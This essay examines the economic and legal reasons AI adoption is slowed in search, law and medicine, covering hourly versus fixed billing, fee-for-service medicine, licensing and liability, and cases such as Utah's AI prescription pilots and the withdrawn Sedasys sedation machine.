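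By paying Apple a share of its search revenue, Google in effect gave a likely entrant an incumbent's incentives. Apple had no search engine to protect, but it had income that a new one would have replaced. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' Remedies Proposed Findings of Fact* (2025) cites testimony from Eddy Cue, a senior Apple executive, who could not disagree when asked whether the payments had discouraged Apple from building its own search engine.

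The evidence that Google held its chatbots back to protect advertising is weaker. Its managers did monitor the risk. The U.S. Department of Justice cites internal calculations of how supplying search results to Meta's chatbot would affect Google's search revenue, and Google's research found the overall impact to be "small". The department also cites testimony that, as of 2025, chatbots were not taking searches away from Google, and that people seldom used them for the shopping queries that interest advertisers. Google's revenue from search and related services rose from over $175 billion in 2023 to over $198 billion in 2024. After Google began putting AI summaries above its search results in 2024, U.S. searches rose by 1.5 to 2 percent.

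A replacement effect arises only if the new product takes sales from the old one. On these figures, Google had little to fear from chatbots in their first two years. But its managers could not have known that in 2021, and their fears at the time are what would explain the delay.

Fear of errors has more direct support. In December 2022, CNBC reported that Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, had told staff that the company was moving more conservatively than a small start-up because wrong answers put its reputation at greater risk. Dean said this after ChatGPT's release, and caution is a more flattering explanation than protecting advertising revenue. But Google's later choices fit what Dean said. Google shows AI summaries only for some searches, and according to testimony that the U.S. Department of Justice cites, it tuned the model behind them for factual accuracy, giving up some of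 the model's creative ability. A company worried only about advertising would have had less reason to make that trade.

Some of the evidence also fits Christensen's account. The department quotes an internal Google document about the company's "innovator's dilemma". According to the document, "existing metrics only reward incremental improvements", and Search might not stay competitive for long without dramatic changes. This describes a firm whose way of measuring success favours its existing product, rather than one that has worked out how much a chatbot would cost it.

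The best evidence that competition mattered is that Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023, about three months after ChatGPT came out. Language models still made things up. Fear of errors may well have kept Google from releasing a chatbot earlier, but Google weighed the risk of errors against the risk of losing its users, and ChatGPT made the second risk much larger. ChatGPT may also have made errors less embarrassing, since the public had now seen another company's chatbot make them.

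The threat took longer to be recognized in court. MLex, a legal news service, quotes the judge as observing that no witness at the 2023 trial had described generative AI as a near-term threat to search engines. Their silence is significant because Google was defending itself against a monopoly charge, and pointing to a dangerous new rival would have helped its case. In September 2025 the same judge wrote that generative AI had "changed the course of this case". Bloomberg Law's *Google Saved From Breakup in Antitrust Case by AI Threat* (2025) reports that Google escaped the harshest remedies because of that threat.

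Gabriel Weinberg, the head of the rival search engine DuckDuckGo, testified that Google took two and a half years after ChatGPT to introduce AI Mode, a version of search built around longer, AI-written answers. The U.S. Department of Justice attributes this to a lack of competition. Weinberg's company stood to gain from the case. Google had also added AI summaries to its results a year before AI Mode, so two and a half years overstates how long it kept AI out of search.

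The delay before ChatGPT was even shorter. Google announced Bard 21 months after LaMDA, and if LaMDA was too unreliable to be worth releasing, some of that time was not a deployment lag. But OpenAI's entry ended the wait, and Google might have waited much longer without it.

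## Being paid by the hour, the procedure or the user

Unlike Arrow's monopolist, a law firm that charges by the hour can lose money by adopting a better technology. The outcome depends on what else its lawyers can do with their time and on what its clients will accept.

### A ten-hour task that takes four

Suppose a law firm charges $500 an hour for a brief that takes 10 hours to draft, and AI cuts this to 4 hours. The bill falls from $5,000 to $2,000, so the client gets the whole saving. Under a fixed fee of $5,000, the client would still pay $5,000 and the firm would save six hours of work. Its income per hour worked would rise from $500 to $1,250.

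Spare hours are worth something to the firm only if it sells them or stops paying for them. This is what the firm earns from the same ten hours of a lawyer's time:

| How the firm charges for the brief | Spare hours left idle | Spare hours sold elsewhere at $500 |
|---|---|---|
| By the hour, without AI | $5,000 (no spare hours) | $5,000 (no spare hours) |
| By the hour, with AI | $2,000 | $5,000 |
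| Fixed fee of $5,000, with AI | $5,000 | $8,000 |

With AI, the fixed-fee firm is $3,000 ahead of the hourly firm in either column. The hourly firm loses nothing if it resells all six freed hours, but if it resells none, it has to multiply its rate by 2.5, to $1,250, to break even. If it resells a share *s* of the six hours and multiplies its rate by *m*, it breaks even when *m* × (4 + 6*s*) = 10. A firm that resells half the hours needs a rate of about $714.

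One way for the firm to resell the hours is to win more work of the same kind. It needs 2.5 times as many briefs at $2,000 each, so clients must spend as much on briefs in total as before. Growth on that scale is plausible for contract reviews, since many small businesses now sign contracts without one. It is less plausible for briefs, since few companies will get into more lawsuits just because they have become cheaper.

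Law firms' hourly rates are rising, but much too slowly to offset a 60 percent cut in the hours a task takes, which would require a rate 2.5 times as high. The rates that large American firms agreed with clients rose 7.3 percent in 2025, according to Thomson Reuters' *2026 Report on the State of the US Legal Market* (2026). At that pace, rates would take 13 years to reach 2.5 times their current level. A whole firm needs a much smaller increase, since AI speeds up only some of its work. If AI removes 60 percent of the hours from a fifth of the firm's work, total hours fall by 12 percent, and a rate increase of about 14 percent covers the loss.

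Even then, the rate increase makes up for the lost hours only if clients accept it because of AI. A firm that could have raised its rates anyway would have earned more by raising them and keeping the hours. Thomson Reuters found that firms' leaders were not citing AI to justify higher rates and were more worried about proving that their firms were still worth the current rates. Record profits therefore don't show that the billing penalty has gone away.

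Some of the hours AI saves would not have earned the firm anything. Firms collect only 85.6 percent of the value of the time their associates (junior lawyers) record, partly because partners write off work they think took too long. On the ten-hour brief, that means $4,280 rather than $5,000. If AI first removes the time the firm would have written off, the brief can shrink to about eight and a half hours without the firm losing any money. Thomson Reuters offers this as one reason firms are hiring and buying AI at the same time. Cutting the brief to four hours would still cost the firm $2,280.

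### What a lawyer may charge for saved time

Under Formal Opinion 512, the American Bar Association's 2024 guidance on generative AI, an hourly firm may not avoid the loss by using AI and still billing for ten hours. A lawyer who has agreed to charge by the hour must bill for the time actually spent. If AI helps draft a court filing in 15 minutes, the lawyer may charge for those 15 minutes and for the time spent checking the draft.

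The opinion also affects fixed fees, the obvious alternative. Fees of every kind must be reasonable, and under the opinion, charging the same flat fee may be unreasonable when AI has made the work much quicker. Josten (2025), in *Is ABA Formal Opinion 512 off the mark?*, objects that this measures the value of legal work by time. By that logic, a lawyer who wrote a will by hand would have a better claim to a large fee than one who produced the same will quickly. Josten also worries that a client could agree to a price, get a good result, and then dispute the fee because the work went fast.

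Under the opinion, an unchanged flat fee *may* be unreasonable, but the fee doesn't have to fall in proportion to the hours. If it did, the $5,000 brief would cost $2,000 under either arrangement, and the firm would have no more reason to use AI than if it billed by the hour. The opinion is also only advisory, since the states set the binding rules. Josten suggests telling clients at the outset that the firm will use the best technology it can. A client who agrees to a price on that basis can hardly claim later to be surprised by the speed.

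The opinion protects clients who can't tell how long a job should take. But a firm deciding whether to switch to fixed fees will see a risk it didn't face when it billed for ten hours it had actually worked.

### More AI without lower bills

In the United States, the use of hourly billing for legal work has barely changed. Thomson Reuters found that 90 percent of the legal spending in its data still goes through standard hourly arrangements. *Reports of the Billable Hour's Demise Are Greatly Exaggerated, 8am Data Finds* (Ambrogi, 2026) describes billing records from more than 60,000 mostly small and midsized firms. In the first half of 2026, 47.7 percent of them billed only by the hour, up from 46.6 percent a year earlier. Flat fees fell from 16 to 15 percent of invoices.

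Lawyers have taken up AI quickly. *The AI Tipping Point for Law Firms* (8am, 2026), which uses survey answers from September and October 2025, reports that the share of legal professionals who use general-purpose AI for work rose from 31 to 69 percent in a year. Firm-wide adoption was much lower, at 34 percent, up from 21. A more recent survey found faster growth at large firms, which depend heavily on hourly work. *Full Generative AI Rollout More Than Doubles at US Law Firms* (Blake, 2026) reports that 56 percent of firms with at least 150 lawyers said they had fully implemented generative AI across multiple practice areas, up from 23 percent a year earlier.

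Most of these figures come from companies that benefit if lawyers believe their competitors are buying technology. Thomson Reuters sells legal research and AI tools, Clio sells software for running a law firm, and 8am sells billing and payment software. Their surveys also disagree. LawSites (2024) reported Clio's finding that 79 percent of legal professionals used AI in 2024, yet 8am's figure for 2025 was 31 percent. The jump from 31 to 69 percent may therefore partly reflect who answered the survey and how they understood the question. The invoices that 8am processes are better evidence than survey answers, though they cover only its own customers.

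Clio has also changed its message. In 2024 it estimated that AI could automate up to 74 percent of hourly billable tasks, and warned that firms that kept billing by the hour might lose revenue. Its *2026 Legal Trends Report*, published in October 2026, reports that billable time is rising. Lawyers recorded 39 percent of their working day as billable in 2025, and Clio projects 42 percent for 2026, which is about 14 more minutes in an eight-hour day. Firms that use Clio's AI recorded 8.1 percent more revenue per lawyer than comparable firms without it.

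AI may be responsible for some of this. It can free lawyers from unpaid administration, and software can catch billable minutes they used to forget to write down. But busy, growing firms are also more likely to buy AI, and the billable share had been rising since 2016, when it was 28 percent. Ambrogi describes a similar change in the 8am records. Firms with at least 11 employees billed nearly 12 percent more hours while recording slightly fewer, because they invoiced a larger share of the time they recorded.

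Large law firms have had plenty of work. *Biglaw Is Riding The AI Boom To A Record First Half* (Rubino, 2026), which covers a survey by the bank Wells Fargo, reports that revenue at the 200 highest-earning American firms rose 12.4 percent in the first half of 2026 and net income rose 17.5 percent. The bank credits much of the activity to the AI boom, since companies building data centres and preparing to go public need lawyers. *Surge in BigLaw's first-quarter revenues, new Wells Fargo data shows* (ABA Journal, 2026) reports that hours grew 4.5 percent in the first quarter.

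Firms that bill by the hour have the least reason to avoid AI when demand is strong, because they can more easily resell the hours it frees. Thomson Reuters (2026) found in the second quarter that the year was on course to be the strongest for legal demand since 2021, although in January Thomson Reuters had forecast that demand would shrink by the middle of the year. Weak demand would be a harder test of how willing these firms are to save time, and they haven't faced it since they bought AI software.

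The saved time is also hard to see in industry figures. Thomson Reuters' *Law Firm Financial Index Q1 2026* (2026) shows productivity, meaning billable hours per lawyer, down by only 0.4 percent from a year earlier. If AI were cutting ten-hour tasks to four across much of the work, firms would have had to find a great deal of new work to keep hours that steady. These figures can't show whether they did or whether AI is still saving little of the time that clients pay for.

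### Does hourly billing delay AI, or only lower prices?

In *Show Me the Incentives*, Harrington argues that hourly billing is one reason AI has not yet transformed legal work. Harrington also cites a survey in which more than 80 percent of leaders at midsize firms reported fear of AI among their lawyers, mostly because the lawyers didn't trust its output. A lawyer who bills a flat fee would have the same worry.

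AI has spread through large firms that bill by the hour, which is strong evidence against the simplest version of the argument, that such firms will not use it. This is weaker evidence about deployment, since associates at those firms may still do most of the document review by hand. If hourly billing matters, AI should spread first to work that firms can't bill for, such as administration and drafting time that partners would have written off, and only later to the large reviews that bring in revenue.

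Britain and Ireland offer a rough comparison with the United States. Legal Futures' *Inside the UK & Ireland Legal Insights Report 2026* (2026) puts fixed fees at 53 percent of matters there and hourly billing at 32 percent. Clio's *Legal AI Use Is Widespread in UK&I, But Integration Challenges Remain* (2026) reports nearly universal AI adoption among legal professionals. In the United States, adoption is 71 percent among lawyers working alone, 75 percent at small firms and 86 percent at mid-sized ones, according to Clio figures cited in the North Carolina Bar Association's *By The Numbers*. Adoption is therefore modestly higher where fixed fees are common, as the incentive argument implies. But the mix of work may also differ, and AI may be leading firms to adopt fixed fees by speeding up their work, rather than fixed fees leading them to adopt AI.

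Differences in the type of work also make comparisons within the United States difficult. In the 8am records, flat fees account for 87.7 percent of invoices at firms that handle traffic offences and 2.8 percent at family law firms. AI would probably spread faster in traffic cases however firms charged, because those cases are more alike. Still, if firms were changing how they charge to keep the savings from AI, immigration law would be a likely place to start, since flat fees are already normal there. But flat fees' share of invoices at immigration firms fell over the year, from 68.4 to 64 percent.

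There is better evidence that prices are slow to respond. Clio's *Small Law Firms Lag Larger Peers on Using AI to Grow Revenue* finds that 86 percent of lawyers working alone and 78 percent of small firms have not changed their pricing because of AI, compared with 46 percent of the largest firms. (According to Law360's *Small Law AI Use Isn't Translating Into Revenue, Report Says* (2026), 1,202 of the nearly 3,000 people surveyed were Clio customers.) A firm that charges by the hour and keeps its pricing the same still bills clients for fewer hours when it saves time. The North Carolina Bar Association calls this an unplanned discount, which the firm gives whenever it fails to fill the freed time. But hours at large firms have not fallen and their rates have risen, so their clients as a group are not paying less.

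Clients have not pushed hard for discounts. Only 6 percent of the legal professionals in 8am's survey said clients were asking for price cuts because of AI. More than 80 percent of senior corporate lawyers do not require their outside firms to use AI, according to Thomson Reuters, and most clients don't know whether their firms do. Firms complain that when they propose a fixed price, the client's purchasing staff divide it by the estimated hours and compare the result with last year's rate. Clients say they are waiting for firms to propose something better.

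A company can avoid this negotiation by giving the work to its own legal department. If an employee takes over the ten-hour task from an outside firm, the company saves the whole $5,000 and pays for four hours of the employee's time. In a 2024 survey, 52 percent of corporate legal staff expected a larger share of work to move in-house within five years. The Professions Cloud's *Clients Are Doing the AI Math* (2026) reports a more recent finding by Everlaw, which sells litigation software, that in-house teams are using AI to spend less on outside lawyers. Large firms' record revenues suggest that they have so far replaced any work they lost this way.

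The American evidence is stronger for the claim that hourly billing delays price cuts than for the claim that it delays AI adoption. Hourly billing may also keep AI out of the most lucrative tasks, but we can't tell from adoption figures whether it does.

### Doctors who earn a fee for each service

Much of American medicine is paid for by the service. Each service has a billing code from a list that the American Medical Association maintains, and Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, sets a rate for most codes. Private insurers often base their own rates on Medicare's. As with a lawyer's fixed fee, a radiologist who reads a scan in six minutes instead of ten earns the same amount in less time. But if AI makes the reading unnecessary, the radiologist loses the fee.

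A clinic that sees 20 patients a day at $100 each takes in $2,000. Software that writes up the doctor's notes might save enough time for two more visits, which would raise income to $2,200. Software that answers patients' questions at home might prevent four visits and cut income to $1,600. If the clinic has a waiting list, other patients will take those four appointments and it will lose no income. Many doctors have waiting lists because doctors are in short supply. A backlog of work protects an hourly law firm in the same way.

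An AI scribe is software that listens to a medical visit and drafts the record. Insurers generally pay nothing extra for it, but it can raise income through existing billing codes. A doctor can choose the code for an office visit based on the complexity of the medical decisions, and a fuller note may justify a better-paid code. In JAMA Network Open, Holmgren and colleagues found that doctors at the University of California, San Francisco who adopted a scribe billed about 6 percent more work, worth roughly $3,000 a year per doctor at Medicare's rates. A $250 monthly subscription would use up all of that, so higher billing alone is a fairly weak reason to buy.

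Spending has nevertheless gone mostly to tools of this kind. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, estimated that health-care organisations spent $1.4 billion on AI in 2025, including about $600 million on scribes and $450 million on software that prepares codes and bills.

This fits the incentive argument, but notes and bills are also among the safest places to start, because a doctor can correct a bad note before it harms anyone. Kaiser Permanente, which is both an insurer and a provider of care, helps separate the explanations. Its income comes mainly from members' premiums, so it gains much less from billing extra visits. In 2024 it made a scribe available across its 40 hospitals and more than 600 medical offices. Relief from paperwork seems to be reason enough to adopt one. (Kaiser does have some interest in fuller notes, because Medicare pays private plans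 more for members with more recorded illnesses.)

A billing code can also let someone else earn income from software that replaces a doctor's reading of an image. In 2018 American regulators authorised software that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs without a specialist looking at them, and it got its own billing code in 2021. A family doctor who buys the software can enter the market for eye examinations and earn fees that would otherwise have gone to an eye specialist.

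The code did not lead to rapid deployment. Wu and colleagues, in *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims*, searched a large database of claims from 2018 to mid-2023 and found 15,097 for the eye software, although about 38 million Americans have diabetes and most of them need regular eye examinations. Software that estimates blood flow in the heart's arteries had 67,306 claims. It analyses a scan that the hospital has already billed for, and the hospital then bills for the analysis as well. Clinics that wanted the eye software had to buy a special camera and fit the photographs into an ordinary appointment, so billing does not explain the whole difference. These counts are now more than three years old.

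Some AI tools have no billing code that pays for them, so the buyer has to find the money elsewhere. In 2020 Medicare agreed to temporarily pay hospitals up to $1,040 extra per patient for Viz.ai software that alerts specialists to possible strokes. After such a payment ends, a hospital has to cover the cost by treating patients faster or attracting more stroke patients.

Insurers can also take back part of what doctors gain from speed. In January 2026 Medicare cut the part of its rates that pays for the doctor's work by 2.5 percent for most services that it does not value by time, assuming that doctors get quicker at them. Ordinary office visits were exempt. If Medicare repeats such cuts, a doctor who ignores new tools will earn less for the same work, which is a stronger push towards AI than hourly fees give any law firm.

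### User accounts, audits and results

Companies that sell business software often charge for each user account, or "seat". Suppose a shop has 100 people answering customers' questions and pays $100 a month for each account. If AI answers half the questions and the shop needs only 50 people, the software company's income from the shop falls from $10,000 to $5,000 a month. The software company therefore has a reason to sell AI that helps each person work better but not AI that replaces them, unless it changes what it charges for.

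Investors took this threat seriously in February 2026, when Anthropic released add-ons that let its Cowork agent do specialised office work, including legal work. Shares in software and data companies, including Thomson Reuters, fell sharply. The losses spread to financial companies, and Bloomberg put the total at about $285 billion. Investors feared that customers would need fewer accounts or replace the software altogether, though most of the companies had not yet reported losing business in either way.

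One alternative is an *outcome-based fee*, which the buyer pays only for a result. Intercom, which sells customer-service software, charges 99 cents for each question that its AI agent resolves. In the shop's case, a similar fee would replace the seller's revenue from the 50 lost accounts once the AI resolved about 5,000 questions a month. Under such a fee, the seller earns more as its AI improves. But the buyer and seller have to agree on what counts as a result, and a customer who gives up and closes the chat can look much like one who got an answer.

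Lawyers have long charged by outcome in many injury cases, taking a share of the compensation if they win and nothing if they lose. A lawyer who wins $50,000 for a client and takes 30 percent earns $15,000 whether the case took 100 hours or 40. These lawyers have a strong incentive to use AI on their largest tasks, so they would make a good comparison group for firms that bill by the hour.

Auditors and consultants often agree on a price in advance, based on the hours they expect to work. If AI reduces those hours, the firm keeps the savings until the client renegotiates, so its gain from AI is large at first and smaller later. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, had told its own auditor, Grant Thornton, to pass on savings from AI or risk losing the job. The fee for auditing KPMG's international organisation fell from $416,000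 to $357,000, or 14 percent. KPMG earns much of its income from audits, and its clients can now make the same demand.

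## Licences, ownership rules and liability

A firm can change how it charges if its customers agree, but the law determines who may give legal advice or prescribe drugs. Incumbents often help write the rules, though, and sometimes enforce them.

### Four legal gates

Four kinds of rule can stop AI that already works. Different authorities control them, and opening one gate leaves the others shut.

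| Gate | How it can stop AI that works | Who can open it in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Who may do the work | Only a licensed professional may advise a client or renew a prescription | State legislatures and licensing agencies; for law, mostly state supreme courts |
| Who may own the firm | A software company can't own a law firm, even if lawyers check every answer | State supreme courts for law; legislatures for medicine |
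| Which products a company may sell | Software that counts as a medical device needs approval first | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) |
| Who answers for errors | A doctor or firm avoids AI for fear of paying for its mistakes | Courts, legislatures, and insurers willing to cover the risk |

### Legal advice and the ownership of law firms

American states ban the *unauthorised practice of law*, which broadly means that only a licensed lawyer may apply the law to someone's particular circumstances. Anyone may publish a general guide to tenants' rights, but without a licence it may be illegal to tell a particular tenant what to write to their landlord. The ban therefore restricts the most useful software most. Selling a blank form is usually safe, but offering a program that reads the tenant's lease and drafts the letter may be illegal, however good the letter is.

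The most closely watched challenge to the ban, *Upsolve v. James*, concerns people rather than software. Upsolve, a non-profit, wants to train non-lawyers, including a pastor in the South Bronx, to give free advice to people being sued by debt collectors in New York. In 2022 a federal judge stopped the state from enforcing its ban against them. An appeals court threw out that order in September 2025 (Keckley, 2025, *2nd Circ. Allows NY AG To Curb Nonprofit's Debtor Coaching*). The court held that the ban regulates speech but is neutral about content, so the state needs to meet only a moderate standard to justify it.

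A new trial judge dismissed the case in March 2026. According to Bloomberg Government's *New York Defeats Debt Counseling Group's Free Speech Lawsuit* (2026), the judge found that the state has a substantial interest in protecting the public from incompetent or unethical representation. The Supreme Court declined to step in, and the case is now back at the appeals court. The Manhattan Institute's *Amicus Brief*, which supports Upsolve, says the main question is whether the state must show with evidence that the advice harms anyone. If the state must do so, a company with good AI could challenge the ban by showing its results, which may not help otherwise.

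Ownership rules also restrict who can sell AI legal services. In most states only lawyers may own a law firm or share its fees, so a software company can't hire lawyers to check its AI's contract reviews and then sell those reviews to the public at a flat price. It has to sell its software to law firms, many of which bill by the hour, or to companies' own legal departments. Defenders of the rule worry that outside investors would push lawyers to put profit ahead of clients.

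Arizona's supreme court abolished its ban on non-lawyers owning law firms and began licensing firms with outside owners in 2021. KPMG got a licence in 2025. Lawyers must still take responsibility for these firms' legal work. Utah's supreme court went further in 2020 with a trial programme that can waive both the ownership rule and the ban on unauthorised practice, though it later tightened the conditions for entry. Many of Arizona's early licensees were personal-injury firms looking for outside money, which suggests that the ownership rule was not the only thing holding back AI law firms.

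England has looser rules on both points. Anyone may give general legal advice, and only a few "reserved" activities, such as conducting a lawsuit, require authorisation. Non-lawyers may own law firms. In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority authorised Garfield.Law, the first firm in England and Wales to provide regulated legal services purely through AI. It helps businesses recover debts of up to £10,000 in the small claims court, and New Law Journal's *AI law firm gets regulatory approval* (2025) puts its price at £2 per letter. The regulator's *Register of licensed bodies (ABS)* names one solicitor, Philip Young, as head of both the firm's legal practice and its finances. English rules let AI write the firm's letters as long as a human lawyer is accountable for the firm.

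These looser rules, along with fixed fees, could partly explain why British and Irish lawyers are modestly ahead of American lawyers in adopting AI.

### Utah's AI prescriptions

In medicine, *scope-of-practice* rules define which tasks each profession may do. A state may let nurse practitioners (nurses with advanced training) prescribe drugs on their own, or it may require a doctor to supervise them. These rules normally don't allow software to prescribe.

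Utah can suspend such rules for a single company through an agreement with its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature set up in 2024. The agency that regulates the profession must also sign. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, an agreement lasts up to 12 months, and the office may extend it twice. Each agreement covers one set of tasks, and the state can end it at any time.

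Doctronic, the first company to use this route for prescriptions, launched its service in January 2026. Its AI confirms a patient's identity, finds the existing prescription in a national pharmacy database, asks about side effects and other drugs, and recommends a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days. The service covers 191 common drugs, including psychiatric medicines and birth control, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The AI may not prescribe a new drug, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance.

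Oversight loosens in three phases. In the first phase, a doctor must approve every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. After 250 renewals within a group of drugs, that group can move to the second phase if the state agrees. The AI then sends renewals directly to the pharmacy, and a doctor reviews them soon afterwards. In the third phase, doctors check a random sample. Seven months after the launch, Doctronic was still in the first phase.

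Fierce Healthcare also reports results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and Doctronic's doctors agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. It referred the other 28 percent to a doctor, and reviewers called 31 percent of these referrals overly cautious. So out of every 100 requests, doctors disagreed with six or seven recommended renewals and found about nine referrals overly cautious. The sample was small and the reviewers worked for the company, though the state has started an independent review.

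The strongest local opposition came from the Utah Medical Licensing Board, whose members include practising doctors and physician assistants. In April 2026 the board called on the state to suspend the programme immediately (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). It had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. The board argued that every refill needs a fresh clinical judgement, because a patient who keeps renewing a drug without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

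The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) noted that doctors were still approving every renewal and that the board's role was advisory. If the board had controlled the waiver, the pilot would probably have stopped. The two sides have since set up a joint working group. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that board members helped develop the next pilot.

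That pilot, which Nolla Health began on 5 October 2026, lets AI write new prescriptions. Adults with mild to moderate acne fill in a questionnaire and scan their face with a phone. The AI can prescribe only creams and similar treatments for the skin, and it has to turn away or refer pregnant patients and severe cases. Lund (2026), in *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'*, gives a starting price of $4.99 a month and describes three stages:

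| Stage | What doctors check | Doctors' reviews per 100 prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Two doctors approve every prescription in advance | 200 |
| Up to 500 patients | One doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 100 |
| Later patients | A doctor reviews a 10 percent sample each month, plus every escalation or side effect | 10 or more |

The first stage may save doctors no time, although it saves patients a visit. By the third stage, the required reviews fall by up to 95 percent. The first stage must last at least four weeks and the second at least eight, so sampling can't begin before the end of December. To advance, Nolla must also reach 95 percent agreement with doctors, have no serious adverse events, and get written approval from the state.

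Legion Health and August AI have since made agreements for prescription refills, and Expect Fitness has made one for physical therapy. Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, reports that two large hospital systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on to the experiment. Evidently, not all established providers share the licensing board's objections. Intermountain also owns an insurer, so it can gain from cheaper care in a way that a doctor paid per visit can't.

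Utah can waive only its own rules. The FDA regulates medical devices, including some software that makes or guides medical decisions, and experts quoted in ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) believe that Doctronic's AI falls under the agency's authority. Doctronic considers its AI part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene. Doctronic can therefore operate without FDA approval for now, but with less security than approval would give it.

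### Who pays when the AI is wrong

Utah's agreements leave liability in place. Every prescription is issued under a named doctor's licence, and the company must either self-insure or buy malpractice cover that includes AI. Utah's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also forbids Nolla from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm.

These conditions protect patients, but personal liability can make a doctor refuse AI even if it is safer. Suppose a doctor renews 2,000 prescriptions a year, and one renewal in 5,000 harms a patient and leads to a claim. The doctor can expect two claims every five years. AI might halve that rate to one in 10,000 and allow the same doctor to oversee 20,000 renewals a year. Each patient would be safer, but the doctor would face two claims a year, five times as many as before.

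An insurer can solve this problem because it considers the cost per renewal. If each claim costs $200,000, the expected cost falls from $40 to $20 per renewal, and the company can pay the premium out of its savings. But the insurer first has to estimate the error rate and guess whom a court will blame. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, the health-law professor Michelle Mello explains that courts haven't settled how liability works for such tools, mostly because no one has yet brought them a case. Doctronic says it has the first malpractice policy of its kind. A few years of claims data would make such policies easier to price, and a hospital that waits until then isn't necessarily trying to protect its income.

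### Did anaesthetists stop the sedation machine?

Sedasys, a machine from Johnson & Johnson, gave patients the sedative propofol during routine examinations of the bowel and stomach. It monitored their vital signs and let a doctor and nurse work without an anaesthetist in the room. Engadget's *J&J's anesthesia-bot loses against its human counterparts* (2016) puts the cost of sedation at $150 to $200 per procedure with the machine, compared with $2,000 with an anaesthetist. Johnson & Johnson nevertheless withdrew the machine in March 2016, less than three years after approval.

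Sedasys is often cited as an example of a profession defeating a machine, and anaesthetists did try to stop it. The American Society of Anesthesiologists objected that the machine lacked safety data and couldn't manage a patient who lost consciousness, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *ASA Responds to FDA's Rejection of Johnson & Johnson's Computer-Assisted Anesthesia Device*. The FDA's outside advisers heard these concerns and still recommended approval in 2009. The FDA rejected the machine in 2010, then approved it in May 2013 after an appeal. The four years between the recommendation and the approval are the best evidence that opposition may have delayed Sedasys, although the FDA could have found the safety concerns valid on their merits.

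The approval was also narrow, covering only healthy patients, two kinds of procedure, and minimal to moderate sedation. Clinics could use Sedasys only where an anaesthesia professional was immediately available to help. A large hospital has one on site, but a small clinic might have to pay for one, which would reduce the saving.

Weak demand better explains what happened next. No law stopped hospitals from buying the machine for its approved uses, but Gizmodo's *Robot Anesthesiologists Lose Their Jobs Because of Humans* reports that only four were using it by mid-2015. Comparing the machine with a $2,000 anaesthetist overstates the savings, because many clinics already had nurses give milder sedatives under the examining doctor's supervision. For those clinics, Sedasys was an extra cost. Where an anaesthetist did attend, the insurer usually received a separate bill for the fee, so a clinic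 that bought the machine didn't necessarily keep the saving.

Safety problems may also have hurt sales. In May 2015 the company began a recall in the FDA's most serious class because some disinfectants were damaging the control unit's plastic. Johnson & Johnson then reorganised its device business. Outpatient Surgery's *Ethicon Pulling Sedasys Anesthesia System* quotes the company's explanation that it wanted to concentrate on faster-growing products.

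*Case study*, from the US government's National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, lists the failure under "no market demand" and gives the society's opposition and the small number of permitted procedures as causes. The opposition may have lowered demand by making hospitals nervous or by keeping the list of procedures short. But few buyers wanted the machine even for its approved uses, so its failure is poor evidence that a profession can stop a profitable machine.

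### A ban on online eye tests

Professional opposition played a clearer part in South Carolina. Opternative, now called Visibly, offered a vision test for use at home on a computer and a phone. A licensed eye doctor reviewed the results and decided whether to prescribe glasses or contact lenses. In 2016 the legislature overrode the governor's veto to ban prescriptions based on such tests.

The state's association of optometrists had campaigned for the ban. In an account published by KevinMD (2024), Opternative's lawyers quote an email in which the association announced with "the utmost pleasure" that the tests were now illegal. The association later presented its success to other states' associations with a slide showing Opternative's name crossed out. The lawyers chose these details, but the emails are the association's own words. Optometrists had money at stake because they charge for examinations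 and many also sell glasses.

The service already had customers in the state when the ban took effect, so neither price nor demand explains why it stopped. Safety is part of the explanation, because a visit to an optometrist can reveal glaucoma and other diseases that a vision test misses, and someone who gets glasses online may skip the visit. FDA clearance was a separate obstacle. The agency warned Opternative in 2017 that it was selling its test without the required clearance, and cleared a version of the test only in 2022.

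South Carolina kept its ban after that clearance. Holdman (2026), in *SC Supreme Court upholds ban of online eye exams*, reports that the state's highest court unanimously upheld it in January 2026, almost ten years after it passed. Concern about unqualified prescribers can't explain the ban either, since a licensed doctor made each decision. If the legislature was worried about missed disease, it could have required an in-person visit every few years and allowed online tests in between.

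### Whom do licences protect?

One argument for licensing is that buyers struggle to judge professional work. A patient with a rash can't easily tell a good diagnosis from a confident bad one, even afterwards, because many rashes clear up anyway. If buyers can't recognise quality, careless sellers can undercut careful ones. Licensing keeps out people who haven't passed an examination, and the threat of losing a licence gives licence holders a reason to behave well. Software that writes fluently even when it is wrong makes quality harder to judge. In 2024, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took action against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether its output matched a human lawyer's.

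Critics of licensing argue that it limits competition and raises licence holders' incomes. In *Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements* (2016), the economist Morris Kleiner and colleagues studied American states that changed what nurse practitioners could do without a doctor. Stricter rules raised the price of a routine check-up for a child by 3 to 16 percent. Doctors earned more and nurse practitioners earned less where only doctors could prescribe controlled substances. The researchers found no effect on infant deaths or malpractice premiums.

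Infant deaths and malpractice premiums are crude measures of quality, and a study of harder cases supports the opposite conclusion. *The Productivity of Professions* (2022), by the economists David Chan and Yiqun Chen, compared nurse practitioners with doctors in the emergency departments of US veterans' hospitals, where chance partly determined who saw which patient. On average, the nurse practitioners used more resources and got worse results, though many of them did better than some doctors. Together, the two studies suggest that restrictions do less for patients in routine care, where Utah's pilots began, than in emergencies.

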